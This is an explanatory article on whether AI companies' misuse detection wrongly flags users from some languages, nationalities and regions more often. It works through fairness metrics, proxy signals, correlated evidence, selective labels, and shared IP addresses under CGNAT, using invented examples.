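# Whether misuse detection flags users from some languages and regions more often

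## What misuse detection does and what an unequal error is

Companies that sell access to AI models publish rules that forbid uses such as fraud, spam, harassment, the sexual exploitation of children, and help with weapons or attacks on computer systems. Misuse detection is the partly automated, partly human process by which a company finds accounts and requests that break these rules. It relies on risk signals, which are observed features that raise or lower suspicion, such as the internet address behind a login, the country of a payment card, the language of a prompt or the time zone on a laptop. Many of these features differ between nationalities, regions and language communities, so a company may wrongly suspect some groups more often than others. It takes data to establish whether this happens, and people who argue about it often mean different things by "more often".

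### From sign-up to a ban

Nino, an invented user, is a Georgian citizen who lives in Warsaw and works as a freelance software tester. She writes most of her prompts in Russian, which she learned at school, and pays with a card from a bank in Tbilisi. One client requires her to connect through a VPN (a virtual private network, which routes her traffic through another computer and hides her own IP address) with a server in Amsterdam.

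Screening starts before Nino types a prompt. Anthropic, which makes Claude, mentions defences against fraudulent sign-ups in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) but does not list the features they rely on. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a help page on account security alerts, *Why am I receiving a ‘Suspicious Activity Alert?’*, which lists logins from unexpected locations or devices, sudden spikes in activity and an unusual number of simultaneous sessions. It advises users whose restrictions persist to switch off any VPN or proxy. OpenAI presents these alerts as protection for the account holder and says they do not necessarily indicate wrongdoing, so the page does not show that the same features count towards a misuse decision. Anthropic does link such features to misuse in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), where it traces networks of fraudulent accounts partly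 through linked IP addresses, request metadata and shared payment methods.

Once Nino starts work, the text of her requests becomes a signal too. Anthropic runs several Claude models at once as classifiers during a conversation, each checking for one kind of violation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI explains that small, fast classifiers choose which content to send to its Safety Reasoner, a larger model that labels content by reasoning from a written policy. The larger model can clear a harmless Russian prompt that a small classifier flags by mistake, but it can't catch a harmful prompt that the small classifier misses, because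 it never receives that prompt.

Some misuse is visible only across many interactions. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for concerns about the whole account. Its investigators also compare patterns such as spikes in activity with typical usage, which depends on who the other users are. A tester who works in bursts the night before a software release, in Russian and from a Dutch address, may look unusual for reasons unrelated to misuse.

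The textbook way to combine these signals is a score. Each signal raises or lowers the score, and the system flags anything above a threshold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes the resulting trade-off: a lower threshold catches more true cases but also more innocent ones, and a higher threshold flags fewer of both. AI companies disclose little about their thresholds beyond having them. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers may temporarily lose access when suspicious activity exceeds "defined thresholds". The company concedes that its systems, which it is still calibrating, may occasionally flag legitimate security research, which is Nino's line of work. An older Anthropic statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, also mentions "rules and thresholds" that trigger automated actions and reviews. Neither company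 gives the values or explains whether the signals feed a single score or a list of separate rules. The difference hardly matters for counting errors, because either design ends in a yes or a no about a request or an account, and a flag is a yes, whatever action follows.

The actions vary widely in severity. At the mild end, Anthropic can add instructions to the hidden text that steers Claude, so that Nino gets a different answer and perhaps never learns why. A classifier can also stop the answer altogether. OpenAI describes warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, with closure possible when violations continue after a warning. A suspension in the week of a release could lose Nino the client. Either company may also ask for identity documents, which would take her five minutes if she has a passport at hand. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical, government-issued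 photo ID. OpenAI checks identity to make sure that users are eligible for the service, according to its help page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

A flag can also harm people other than the user who triggered it. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can send a separate identifier for each of its end users. If it has not done so, OpenAI may respond to one person's flagged activity by revoking the entire organisation's access to the affected models.

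In at least some cases, a person is supposed to review a flagged account before any ban. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes trained reviewers who look at the account in context and may dismiss the matter, escalate it or ban the user. The company says it uses reviewers because automated systems can detect signs of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. Both companies also accept appeals.

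### Counting the errors

Every measure in the debate can be defined using only whether each account is misusing the service and whether the system flags it. The table below gives invented counts for two groups of 10,000 accounts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Misusing accounts | 100 | 500 |
| – flagged | 80 | 400 |
| – missed | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate accounts | 9,900 | 9,500 |
| – flagged | 198 | 190 |
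| All flagged accounts | 278 | 590 |
| **Base rate** | 1% | 5% |
| **Flag rate** | 2.8% | 5.9% |
| **False positive rate** | 2% | 2% |
| **Miss rate** | 20% | 20% |
| **Precision** | 29% | 68% |

The base rate is the share of a group that is misusing the service. The flag rate is the share of the group that the system flags, rightly or wrongly. A false positive is a flag on a legitimate user or a harmless request, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that are flagged, which is 198 out of 9,900 in group A. The miss rate, which many papers call the false negative rate, is the share of misusers the system fails to flag. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 80 out of 278 in group A.

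An unequal error, then, is a gap between groups in the false positive rate or in the miss rate. By that standard the table contains none. It does contain plenty that people might complain about, because "they flag us more often" can stand for any of these claims:

- The system flags members of the group more often (a higher flag rate).
- The system flags innocent members of the group more often (a higher false positive rate).
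- A flag on a member of the group is less often right (lower precision).

Group B has more than twice the flag rate of group A, entirely because it has more real misusers. An innocent person has the same one-in-fifty chance of being flagged in either group. Precision is worse for group A, where about seven in ten flagged accounts are legitimate. A member of A who protests that most flags on the group are mistaken is therefore correct, but so is a company that replies that innocent members of A are no more likely to be flagged than innocent members of B.

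Forcing the flag rates to match would not help. Suppose the service flagged 590 accounts in group A too, and still caught only 80 of the 100 misusers there. It would then flag 510 legitimate accounts, which is 5.2% of the legitimate accounts in group A, compared with 2% in group B. Hardt and colleagues raise a similar objection to requiring equal acceptance rates in lending and hiring, because a decision-maker can satisfy the rule by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other.

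The best-known dispute of this sort concerned COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant in the United States will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who had not reoffended, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, which is a difference in false positive rates. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that its precision was similar for both groups, meaning that a high-risk rating was right about equally often. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County and found support for both claims. In those records, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. Chouldechova proves that with base rates this far apart, an imperfect score with equal precision must have unequal error rates.

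Which measure to use depends on what a flag leads to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates may be preferable for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. A ban is much closer to detention than a passport request is. Because Nino has done nothing wrong, the false positive rate describes her risk of being flagged. Precision is more useful to the reviewer who has to decide how far to trust the flag on her file.

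The base rates in the table are assumed values, not estimates for any real nationality or language. The table also simplifies by holding the false positive rate fixed while the base rate changes. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that when the same threshold applies to every group, the false positive rate tends to rise with the base rate.

Unequal misses deserve as much care as unequal false positives, though they produce fewer complaints. A classifier that rarely flags anything in Georgian would give Georgian speakers a low false positive rate. It would also let through threats and scams in Georgian, and their targets would mostly be other Georgian speakers.

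### Nationality, residence, network location and language

So far the groups have been labeled with letters. In practice someone has to decide how to group users, and Nino's group depends on that choice. Her nationality is Georgian, her country of residence is Poland, her network location on working days is the Netherlands, and her language is Russian.

A company observes some of these attributes directly and guesses at others. It can see the Dutch address and the Russian text. The card suggests a link to Georgia but doesn't establish whether she is a citizen or lives there. No signal shows her nationality until she presents a passport. Each signal can serve as a proxy, a feature that stands in for a group attribute, and in her case the proxies conflict. A system that took Russian text as a sign of a user in Russia would be wrong about both her location and her citizenship.

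The distinction also limits what any one finding can establish. If researchers show that a classifier flags harmless Russian prompts unusually often, the result applies to Nino and to a Russian-speaking pensioner in Riga, but not to a Georgian who writes in English. If a service treats VPN addresses as suspicious, Nino's risk is higher only while she is connected to the client. If it treats cards from Georgian banks as suspicious, her risk is higher wherever she connects from, but her cousin who banks in Poland is unaffected. Nationality still matters, because these features overlap in large populations even when they don't in one person. Hardt and colleagues call the overlaps redundant encodings, and because of them a system can still act on a protected attribute that has been deleted from the data.

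Country of residence also matters because AI companies exclude some countries on purpose. On its appeals page, Anthropic lists "account creation from an unsupported location" as a reason for a ban, alongside repeated violations of its usage policy. If someone is banned for signing up from an excluded country, the access rule has worked as intended. Counting that ban as a false positive would confuse whether the rule is just with whether misuse detection is accurate.

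Access rules can still be applied wrongly. If a faulty address database placed the Amsterdam server in an unsupported country, Nino could lose her account under a rule that does not apply to her, which would be a wrongful flag. Some access rules depend on ownership instead of location. For example, Anthropic refuses commercial access to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. *System Trust and Reporting* gives a single total of 11.4 million accounts banned between January and June 2026, which combines bans under Anthropic's usage policy, terms of service and rules on supported regions.

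### Direct and indirect evidence

Direct evidence comes from the AI companies' own systems and from guard models, which are classifiers, usually built on a language model, that label prompts or responses safe or unsafe. There is little evidence about the companies' systems beyond the descriptions and totals above. Guard models are much easier to study because many are public, and researchers can test them on comparable texts in many languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduces one such model and reports its false positive and miss rates by language. Its developers designed the multilingual training data so that non-Latin script alone would not raise the unsafe score. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) compares guard models with older tools in eleven languages. One older tool, a multilingual toxicity classifier, flagged between 39% and 62% of the harmless cases, depending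 on the language, and missed between 19% and 54% of the implicit hate. The harmless cases were included as a contrast to the hateful ones, so these percentages don't show how often the tool would err on everyday messages.

Even good tests of guard models cover only the part of the process that reads text. They cannot show what happened to Nino's card or her Dutch address, and a public guard model may differ from the one a company runs privately. OpenAI tested its open safeguard models in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but the test measured how well they answered exam questions in a chat. OpenAI notes in its report that this does not directly assess how well they classify content.

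The evidence for the other signals is indirect. It comes from websites that block visitors by internet address, card-fraud scoring, governments that rank benefit claimants by risk, and social media moderation. Some of these fields have far more detailed measurements of errors by country, nationality or dialect than any AI company has published. These results can show that a signal can go wrong in a particular way for particular people. How often it goes wrong at an AI company depends on how much weight the company gives the signal, which AI companies do not disclose.

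## How correlated signals and one threshold produce unequal errors

An AI company could delete nationality from every database that feeds its misuse detection, and the system could still flag legitimate Georgians more often than legitimate Britons. An invented service with users in two regions shows how. Legitimate users there show three risk signals at these rates:

| Signal | Region A | Region B | Ratio |
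|---|---|---|---|
| Shared or VPN address | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| Card from a different country than the address | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Prompt not in English | 10% | 80% | 8 |

### Sorting by region without a region field

The ratio measures how strongly each signal indicates that a user lives in region B. Suppose one legitimate user in ten lives there. Region B is then home to 25% of legitimate users with a shared or VPN address, 18% of those with a mismatched card, and 47% of those who prompt in another language, so a legitimate user with any one of these signals is still more likely to live elsewhere. But if the signals occur independently within each region, the ratios multiply, and 84% of legitimate users who show all three live in region B.

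*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) describes how an algorithm can build a proxy from features that each seem harmless. Even without prompt language, the most revealing feature, 40% of the legitimate users who show both remaining signals live in region B, four times the region's share of users.

The deleted information may also remain in other features. In *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, Zhang and Salle (2023) had GPT-4 guess people's first language from essays they wrote in English. It was right 91.7% of the time on a standard test set, with no training examples for the task. If Nino switched from Russian to English, her spelling mistakes and literal translations might still reveal her language background. But prompts are often shorter than essays, and the experiment does not show that misuse classifiers detect these traces.

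A company that audits its features for proxies can easily overlook small nationalities. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a paper on lending, Sharma (2026) considers an audit that calls a feature a proxy only if some value of it identifies a group with 95% certainty. That value must be 19 times as common inside the group as outside if the group makes up half of all users, but about 614 times as common if the group makes up 3%. Sharma proposes requiring the same ratio for every group instead.

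*Multiple Attribute Fairness* (M Y, Ravindran and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at the software company Adobe, examines a payment fraud model that received no protected attributes as input. The model's false positive rates and miss rates still varied by country. True fraud rates also varied by country, which can make false positive rates differ for reasons explained below, so proxies may not explain the whole difference.

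Sharma notes that lenders who remove proxies usually lose accuracy, and suggests altering a feature instead, for example by capping the length of a credit history so that it no longer reveals old age. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), if base rates differ, features that reveal nothing about the group, either overall or within each outcome class, can't predict the outcome at all.

Withholding group labels from a model can make its errors more unequal. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (Pombal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) added an artificial group label to more than 500,000 online applications for accounts at a European bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. When the groups differed only in fraud rate, withholding the label from the models balanced the error rates. When fraudsters in one group were harder to tell apart from honest applicants,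 withholding it widened the gap in false positives, probably because a model without the label applies the same pattern to everybody, including people the pattern doesn't fit.

### Two signals out of three

Now let the invented service flag anyone who shows at least two of the three signals. To find the false positive rate, add the probabilities of the three possible pairs, then subtract twice the probability of all three signals, because users with all three appear in every pair. With independence inside each region, this gives:

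- Region A: 0.5% + 1% + 0.5% − 2 × 0.05% = 1.9%
- Region B: 3% + 24% + 8% − 2 × 2.4% = 30.2%

This calculation includes only legitimate users. Those in region B are sixteen times as likely to be flagged as those in region A, although no single signal is more than eight times as common in region B. The gap is wider for flags because a flag requires two signals, which multiplies the differences between the regions.

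The company could easily miss this disparity if it looked only at its overall false positive rate, which may seem tolerable at 4.7%. Out of 10,000 legitimate users, the 9,000 in region A receive 171 flags and the 1,000 in region B receive 302, so a tenth of the users receive 64% of the false flags.

Moving the threshold changes the gap in a way that depends on how one measures it:

| Signals needed for a flag | Region A | Region B | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
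|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or more | 23.1% | 87.4% | 64.3 | 3.8 |
| Two or more | 1.9% | 30.2% | 28.3 | 16 |
| All three | 0.05% | 2.4% | 2.4 | 48 |

A stricter rule wrongly flags fewer people in both regions, and if the regions are the same size, most of the people it spares are in region B. But it also increases the ratio between the two regions' false-flag rates. A company could truthfully announce that it had almost closed the gap, based on the difference between the rates, even though a critic could truthfully say that the gap had tripled, based on their ratio.

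The rule gives a signal the same weight everywhere, which is a problem when its value as evidence varies by region. Suppose 80% of misusers in both regions write in a language other than English. In region A, the signal is eight times as common among misusers as among legitimate users, so it is fairly good evidence of misuse. In region B, it is equally common in both groups and provides no evidence, yet it still counts as one of the two signals needed for a flag. Dropping the language signal and requiring both of the others would cut the false positive rates to 0.5% in region A and 3% in region B. That is a large improvement for region B, but its legitimate users would still be six times as likely to be flagged as those in region A. The service would also catch fewer misusers.

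### One cause, several signals

A VPN address and a mismatched card often have a common cause, but the calculation assumed they were independent. For example, a colleague of Nino's in Warsaw might pay with a Polish card and show neither signal at home. When she connects to the client's server in Amsterdam, she gets a VPN address, and her card no longer matches her apparent location. The rule flags her because it counts these as two pieces of evidence, even though one connection caused both.

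*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) borrows Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two different newspapers that rely on the same agency report would be better evidence than two copies of one paper, but weaker than two independent reports. Many risk signals are probably like the two newspapers that share a source, in that they partly overlap but each adds some information.

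A scoring system that treats correlated signals as independent can overstate the probability of misuse. Suppose 1% of users are misusers, and each signal is three times as common among them as among legitimate users. One signal raises the probability of misuse from 1% to about 3%, and three independent signals raise it to 21%. If all three always come from a single cause, the correct figure is still about 3%, so a system that treats them as independent overstates the probability sevenfold. *ANCHOR* (2026) proves that treating factors with a shared hidden cause as independent can lead to systematic overconfidence.

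Overcounting also occurs in real data. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013), a system for diagnosing lymph-node disease missed some subtle links between features and produced probabilities that were too extreme. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013), however, reports that classifiers which assume independence do surprisingly well in many domains with strong dependencies. But a classifier can be accurate overall and still be badly wrong about a small group of users. A model that learns its weights from data can also discount overlapping signals, which a fixed points rule cannot do.

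Overlap between signals can raise the false positive rate in a group that shows few signals and lower it in a group that shows many. If the rates in the first table stay the same but everyone with a mismatched card also has a VPN address, the false positive rate of the two-of-three rule in region A rises from 1.9% to 5.5%, because the 5% of users with a mismatched card now all have two signals. In region B it falls from 30.2% to 26%. Most people there already have the language signal, so one more is enough to flag them, and the overlap means that fewer people have one more. Overlap most hurts people for whom a single unusual circumstance sets off several signals, such as migrants, cross-border workers and the colleague in Warsaw.

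### Precision when misuse is rare

Precision depends on the base rate, the false positive rate and the detection rate, which is the share of misusers that the system flags:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

If 1% of 10,000 accounts belong to misusers and the system detects 90% of those misusers, it flags 90 of them. With a false positive rate of 2%, it also flags 198 legitimate users, and its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 31%. With a false positive rate of 6%, it flags 594 legitimate users, and precision drops to about 13%.

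Catching more misusers would barely improve precision. If the system caught all 100, precision at the 2% false positive rate would rise only from 31% to 34%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson assumes a small installation that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expects that nobody would bother to respond to the alarms.

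In the two-of-three example with independent signals, precision is 32% in region A and 3% in region B, even though both regions have the same base rate and detection rate. A reviewer who trusts flags from both regions equally will wrongly judge many people in region B. A reviewer who learns to dismiss flags from region B will avoid those errors but miss real misuse there.

### Why fair scores and equal error rates conflict

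Both regions have had the same base rate so far. When base rates differ, even well-chosen signals run into a conflict. Chouldechova's proof rests on an identity, which is the precision formula rearranged:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the precision and TPR the detection rate. Multiplying p by TPR gives the share of all users who are correctly flagged. The middle term, (1 − PPV)/PPV, is the number of false flags per correct flag, so multiplying by it gives the share of all users who are falsely flagged. Dividing by 1 − p converts this to a share of legitimate users.

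Suppose a company's misuse detection has a precision of 0.5 and a detection rate of 0.8 in each of two groups, whose misuse rates are 1% and 4%. Among 10,000 accounts in the 1% group, it flags 80 misusers and 80 legitimate users, a false positive rate of about 0.8%. Among 10,000 accounts in the 4% group, it flags 320 misusers and 320 legitimate users, a false positive rate of about 3.3%. A legitimate user in the 4% group is therefore about four times as likely to be flagged, and no choice of signals can change that ratio while precision and detection rate are equal across the two groups.

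The company cannot equalize precision, false positive rates and the share of misusers caught all at once, and Chouldechova sets out the options. The company can accept unequal false positive rates. It can lower the 4% group's false positive rate to 0.8% at the same precision, but then it would catch only about 19% of that group's misusers instead of 80%. Or it can let precision differ, with about 80% of flags correct in the 4% group and 50% in the other. Chouldechova thinks unequal precision may be the best choice in at least some cases, and notes that separate thresholds for each group can produce it.

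Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. Their first condition, calibration within groups, requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. If a system gives some users a 20% probability of misuse, a fifth of those users in region A should be misusers, and so should a fifth of those in region B. Two balance conditions require legitimate users to have the same average score in both groups, and misusers to do so too. All three conditions can hold together only if the system predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

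Calibration requires a group's average score to equal its base rate. Suppose two groups have base rates of 1% and 4%, and in both, legitimate users average a score of 0.5% and misusers 50.5%, which satisfies the balance conditions. The overall average is 1% in the first group, matching its base rate, but only 2.5% in the second, so the second group's scores are too low. Raising them to restore calibration would make that group's legitimate users or its misusers score higher, on average, than their counterparts in the first group.

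Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can still have unequal precision across groups at a given threshold, because one group may have many scores just above the threshold while another may have most of its scores far above it.

Defenders of calibrated scores conclude from these theorems that unequal false positive rates do not by themselves show bias. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if a 20% score meant a 10% chance in one group and a 30% chance in another, a decision-maker would have a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. Critics object that innocent members of the group with the higher base rate receive higher scores through no fault of their own. They take the theorems to show that calibration imposes a burden, and that mathematics cannot settle the moral question of who should bear it. The critics have the better case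 when a flag leads straight to a ban, but the defenders do when a flag only determines what a reviewer looks at first.

Later work has found ways to partly reconcile the two positions. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites a proof that a company can keep its scores calibrated and also equalise the error rates of its final decisions by handling the two at different stages. It also cites experiments in which allowing small violations made it feasible to satisfy several fairness criteria at once, more so with better models. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal precision and equal error rates can coexist when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Fraudsters do this, but it is less clear what a legitimate user whose only bank account is in Tbilisi could change.

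The theorems do not explain the unequal errors of the two-of-three rule. The two regions have equal base rates, so a rule could have both equal false positive rates and equal precision across them. The two-of-three rule has neither, with a false positive rate of 1.9% and precision of 32% in one region, and 30.2% and 3% in the other.

### The cases nobody checks

All these formulas treat the base rate as known, but a company knows only the misuse it has confirmed, and it looks for misuse mainly among the accounts it has already flagged. Past decisions therefore determine which outcomes anyone can observe, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a bank, which never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Similarly, an AI company rarely learns about the misusers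 it left alone, so its records list them as legitimate. If it bans an innocent user who never appeals, its records may permanently list that person as a misuser.

Insurers face the same difficulty, because they can establish fraud only in the claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulated an insurer that always investigates the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. In some simulations, the insurer's model never learned the true pattern, however many claims it processed, whereas a version that chose claims partly at random appeared to learn it.

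Testing a new model against old records does not reveal the problem, because the old system helped produce the records. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated company data, includes a task in which the agent must find couriers who steal orders. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, used the old risk engine's deactivations as labels, along with thefts that staff had confirmed. Its classifier scored .932 against those labels, on a scale where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That score mostly measures agreement with earlier decisions. Astra followed a recommendation in its instructions when it chose those labels, and it wrote in its notes that they did not prove intent.

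Selective labels create a feedback loop when a company uses confirmed cases to decide where to investigate next. Suppose that 1% of accounts are misusing the service in each of two groups of 10,000. Using an old rule that is no better than chance within each group, investigators check 1,000 accounts in group A and 3,000 in group B. They confirm 10 cases in A and 30 in B, so misuse now looks three times as common in B. If the company divides next year's investigations in proportion to confirmed cases, investigators will check 3,000 accounts in B again and confirm about 30 cases again, which will make the old rule seem correct.

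The imbalance can also grow. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who patrols one of two areas each day. The officer picks an area at random, with probability proportional to the number of crimes recorded there, and adds any crime discovered to the records. If the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols depends on the initial records and on chance, so it does not reflect the equal rates. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer ends up patrolling only the 11% area. Including crimes reported by residents reduces the effect but does not remove it.

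The loop should be weaker for an AI company than for this police officer. The company's classifiers can scan conversations from every region, so no group goes entirely unwatched, and outsiders also report misuse. But Ensign and colleagues assume that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. Reports of AI misuse would help as much only if people reported misuse equally reliably in every language and region, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

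Uneven searching also changes what a person's record means. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. The person in that neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there more often lead to arrest. A model that includes neighbourhood will still rate that person as the greater risk, because it learns to predict arrests rather than offences. In simulations where neighbourhood had little to do with offending, adding it to the model improved predictions of arrest and worsened predictions of crime. Past flags on an account could mislead in the same way if a company watches some regions more closely than others.

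Pombal and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels. In the training data but not the test data, they relabelled some honest applicants from one group as fraudsters until the group appeared to have twice the fraud rate of the other. The resulting models gave that group more false positives. When one group really did have twice the fraud rate, relabelling enough of its fraudsters as honest to hide the difference tended to even out error rates. Missing labels can therefore help a group as well as harm it, although in a real service the unrecorded fraud would still have victims.

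Selective labels also weaken the defence that unequal base rates make unequal false positive rates unavoidable. Chouldechova raises this problem for the COMPAS data, which record rearrests, not offences. She cites 2015 figures showing that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the measured base rates and error rates will both be misleading. In the example of the 4,000 investigations, the company would find a threefold difference in base rates created by its own choice of which accounts to investigate. The company would have to show that it had searched equally hard in both groups before using such a difference to justify flagging more innocent people in one of them.

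## IP reputation and shared internet addresses

In the invented service, legitimate users in region B were three times as likely to have a shared or VPN address as those in region A. Real regions differ in a similar way, partly because of how internet registries divided up addresses decades ago.

An IP address's reputation depends on the traffic it sends. Blocklists record addresses caught sending spam, guessing passwords or flooding a site with requests. Rate limits refuse or delay requests from any address that exceeds a set number in a set time, regardless of its history. Anomaly detection compares an address's activity with what is considered normal. An address's activity on some sites can also get it blocked on others. *The Forgotten Preconditions for a Well-Functioning Internet* (2021) describes a service from Akamai, a company that delivers web pages for other firms, which classifies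 addresses as malicious or not based on their activity across Akamai's systems worldwide. Akamai's customers can use these classifications to block visitors they have never seen before.

IP reputation works best when each address has only one user. Cloudflare's *Multi-User IP Address Detection* (2021) compares assuming one user per address to treating IP addresses like mobile phone numbers, and argues that they are closer to postal addresses, which many people can share. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, notes that thousands of requests are almost certainly automated if they come from one person, but probably normal if they come from thousands of people.

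The assumption also fails over time, because many internet providers move addresses from one customer to another. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) examined 151 public blocklists. About 60% listed at least one address that several people were using at once, and about 53% listed at least one from a range where addresses change hands daily. Blocklists removed 77.5% of the addresses in those ranges within two days, but by then a listed address may already have passed to a new household. Some reused addresses stayed listed throughout the 44-day observation period. Most of the shared addresses had only two detected active users, and none had more than 78, but the study could count only users of the file-sharing network BitTorrent, so the true numbers are probably much higher.

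Ramanathan and colleagues surveyed 65 network operators, 59% of whom used blocklists to block traffic directly. Of the 34 who answered the questions about address reuse, 56% thought that address sharing by internet providers made blocklists inaccurate.

### Hundreds of customers behind one address

IPv4, the older and still dominant addressing system, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, describes how the registries gave the largest blocks to organisations in North America and Europe and had run out of unallocated addresses by the early 2010s. Providers in countries that came online later had many new customers but few addresses. Large parts of Africa and South Asia now have among the highest numbers of internet users per address in the world.

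Providers adopted carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), which puts many customers behind one public address. Suppose a student in Dhaka opens a website on a laptop at home. The laptop has a private address that works only inside the flat, and the home router replaces it with a second address. On an ordinary connection, the second address is public and only that household uses it. Under CGNAT, the second address is also private and works only inside the provider's network. A machine at the provider then replaces it with a public address that hundreds or thousands of other customers may be using at the same time. The machine assigns each connection a port number and records which customer it belongs to, so it can pass the website's reply back to the student. The website can't tell from the request how many people share the public address.

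A VPN also puts many people behind one address, but its users usually know they are using one and can often switch it off. The student did not choose CGNAT, probably doesn't know it exists and can't turn it off. Cloudflare's advice to blocked users has included getting a new address from their provider, but Ramanathan and colleagues note that this may be impossible or too expensive.

Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, measured how common such sharing is. One household's traffic varies erratically from hour to hour, but the combined traffic of many households follows a smooth daily cycle. The researchers therefore looked for addresses whose requests to a large content delivery network closely followed such a cycle. In their tests, an address needed at least 50 to 100 subscribers to show this pattern. These addresses made up 1.6%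 of active IPv4 addresses but sent 41% of IPv4 traffic. Among internet providers that serve the public, their share of traffic was 54% in Asia, 51% in Africa and 50% in South America, compared with 29% in North America and 23% in Europe. In Nigeria, they sent 83% of IPv4 traffic, most of it from mobile phones.

The newer addressing system, IPv6, has enough addresses for everyone, but it will not solve the problem of shared addresses soon. Worldwide, about half of heavily shared IPv4 traffic comes from networks whose customers also have IPv6, but in Africa the figure is below 20%. Heavy sharing is also growing, from 36% of IPv4 traffic in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025.

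Address scarcity may explain less of this than engineers tend to assume. In *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues found that 5% of client addresses sent 55% of the web requests in their data, and that the number of addresses a country holds per person hardly predicted how concentrated its traffic was. They suspect that individual providers' decisions matter more. But their concentration score measures how unevenly a country's traffic is spread over its addresses. A country where every address served 500 people equally would score zero, the same as one where everybody had a private address. The result is therefore evidence that addresses per person don't predict concentration, but weaker evidence about how many people share a typical address. It also fits with Giotsas and Fayed's observation that many networks with more addresses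 than users run CGNAT anyway.

### One abuser among five hundred

Let p be the probability that any one user is an abuser, and suppose that n users share an address. Each user is innocent with probability 1 − p. If users are independent of one another, all n are innocent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that the address has at least one abuser is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Now suppose a service blocks every address that has at least one abuser behind it. Dividing p by the formula gives the chance that a randomly chosen user of a blocked address is an abuser. With p at 0.1%, the results are:

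| Users sharing the address | Chance of at least one abuser | Chance that a user of a blocked address is an abuser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.25% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.1% |

Under this rule, an innocent person with a private address is never blocked, but one who shares an address with 499 others has a 39% chance of being blocked. The last column shows that learning someone uses a blocked address with 500 users raises the probability that they are an abuser only from 0.1% to 0.25%. With 5,000 users, the probability hardly changes.

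Real abusers are not spread independently across addresses. If they cluster on a few, fewer addresses have any abusers, and a block is better evidence about the people using the address. Clustering is more plausible for VPNs, which abusers can seek out, than for CGNAT, where the provider decides who shares an address. Blocklists also miss many abusers, and old entries expire, so 39% is an upper estimate for these values of p and n.

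A rate limit can block users who share an address even when none of them is abusing the site. If a site allows 60 requests a minute from each address, and 500 people behind one address each send a request every five minutes, the address sends 100 requests a minute and exceeds the limit.

### Cloudflare's study of CGNAT

The best direct measurement of the harm comes from a study that Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare published in October 2025. They wanted to know whether security systems treat CGNAT addresses worse than others. Web requests don't show whether an address uses CGNAT, so they first had to work out which ones do.

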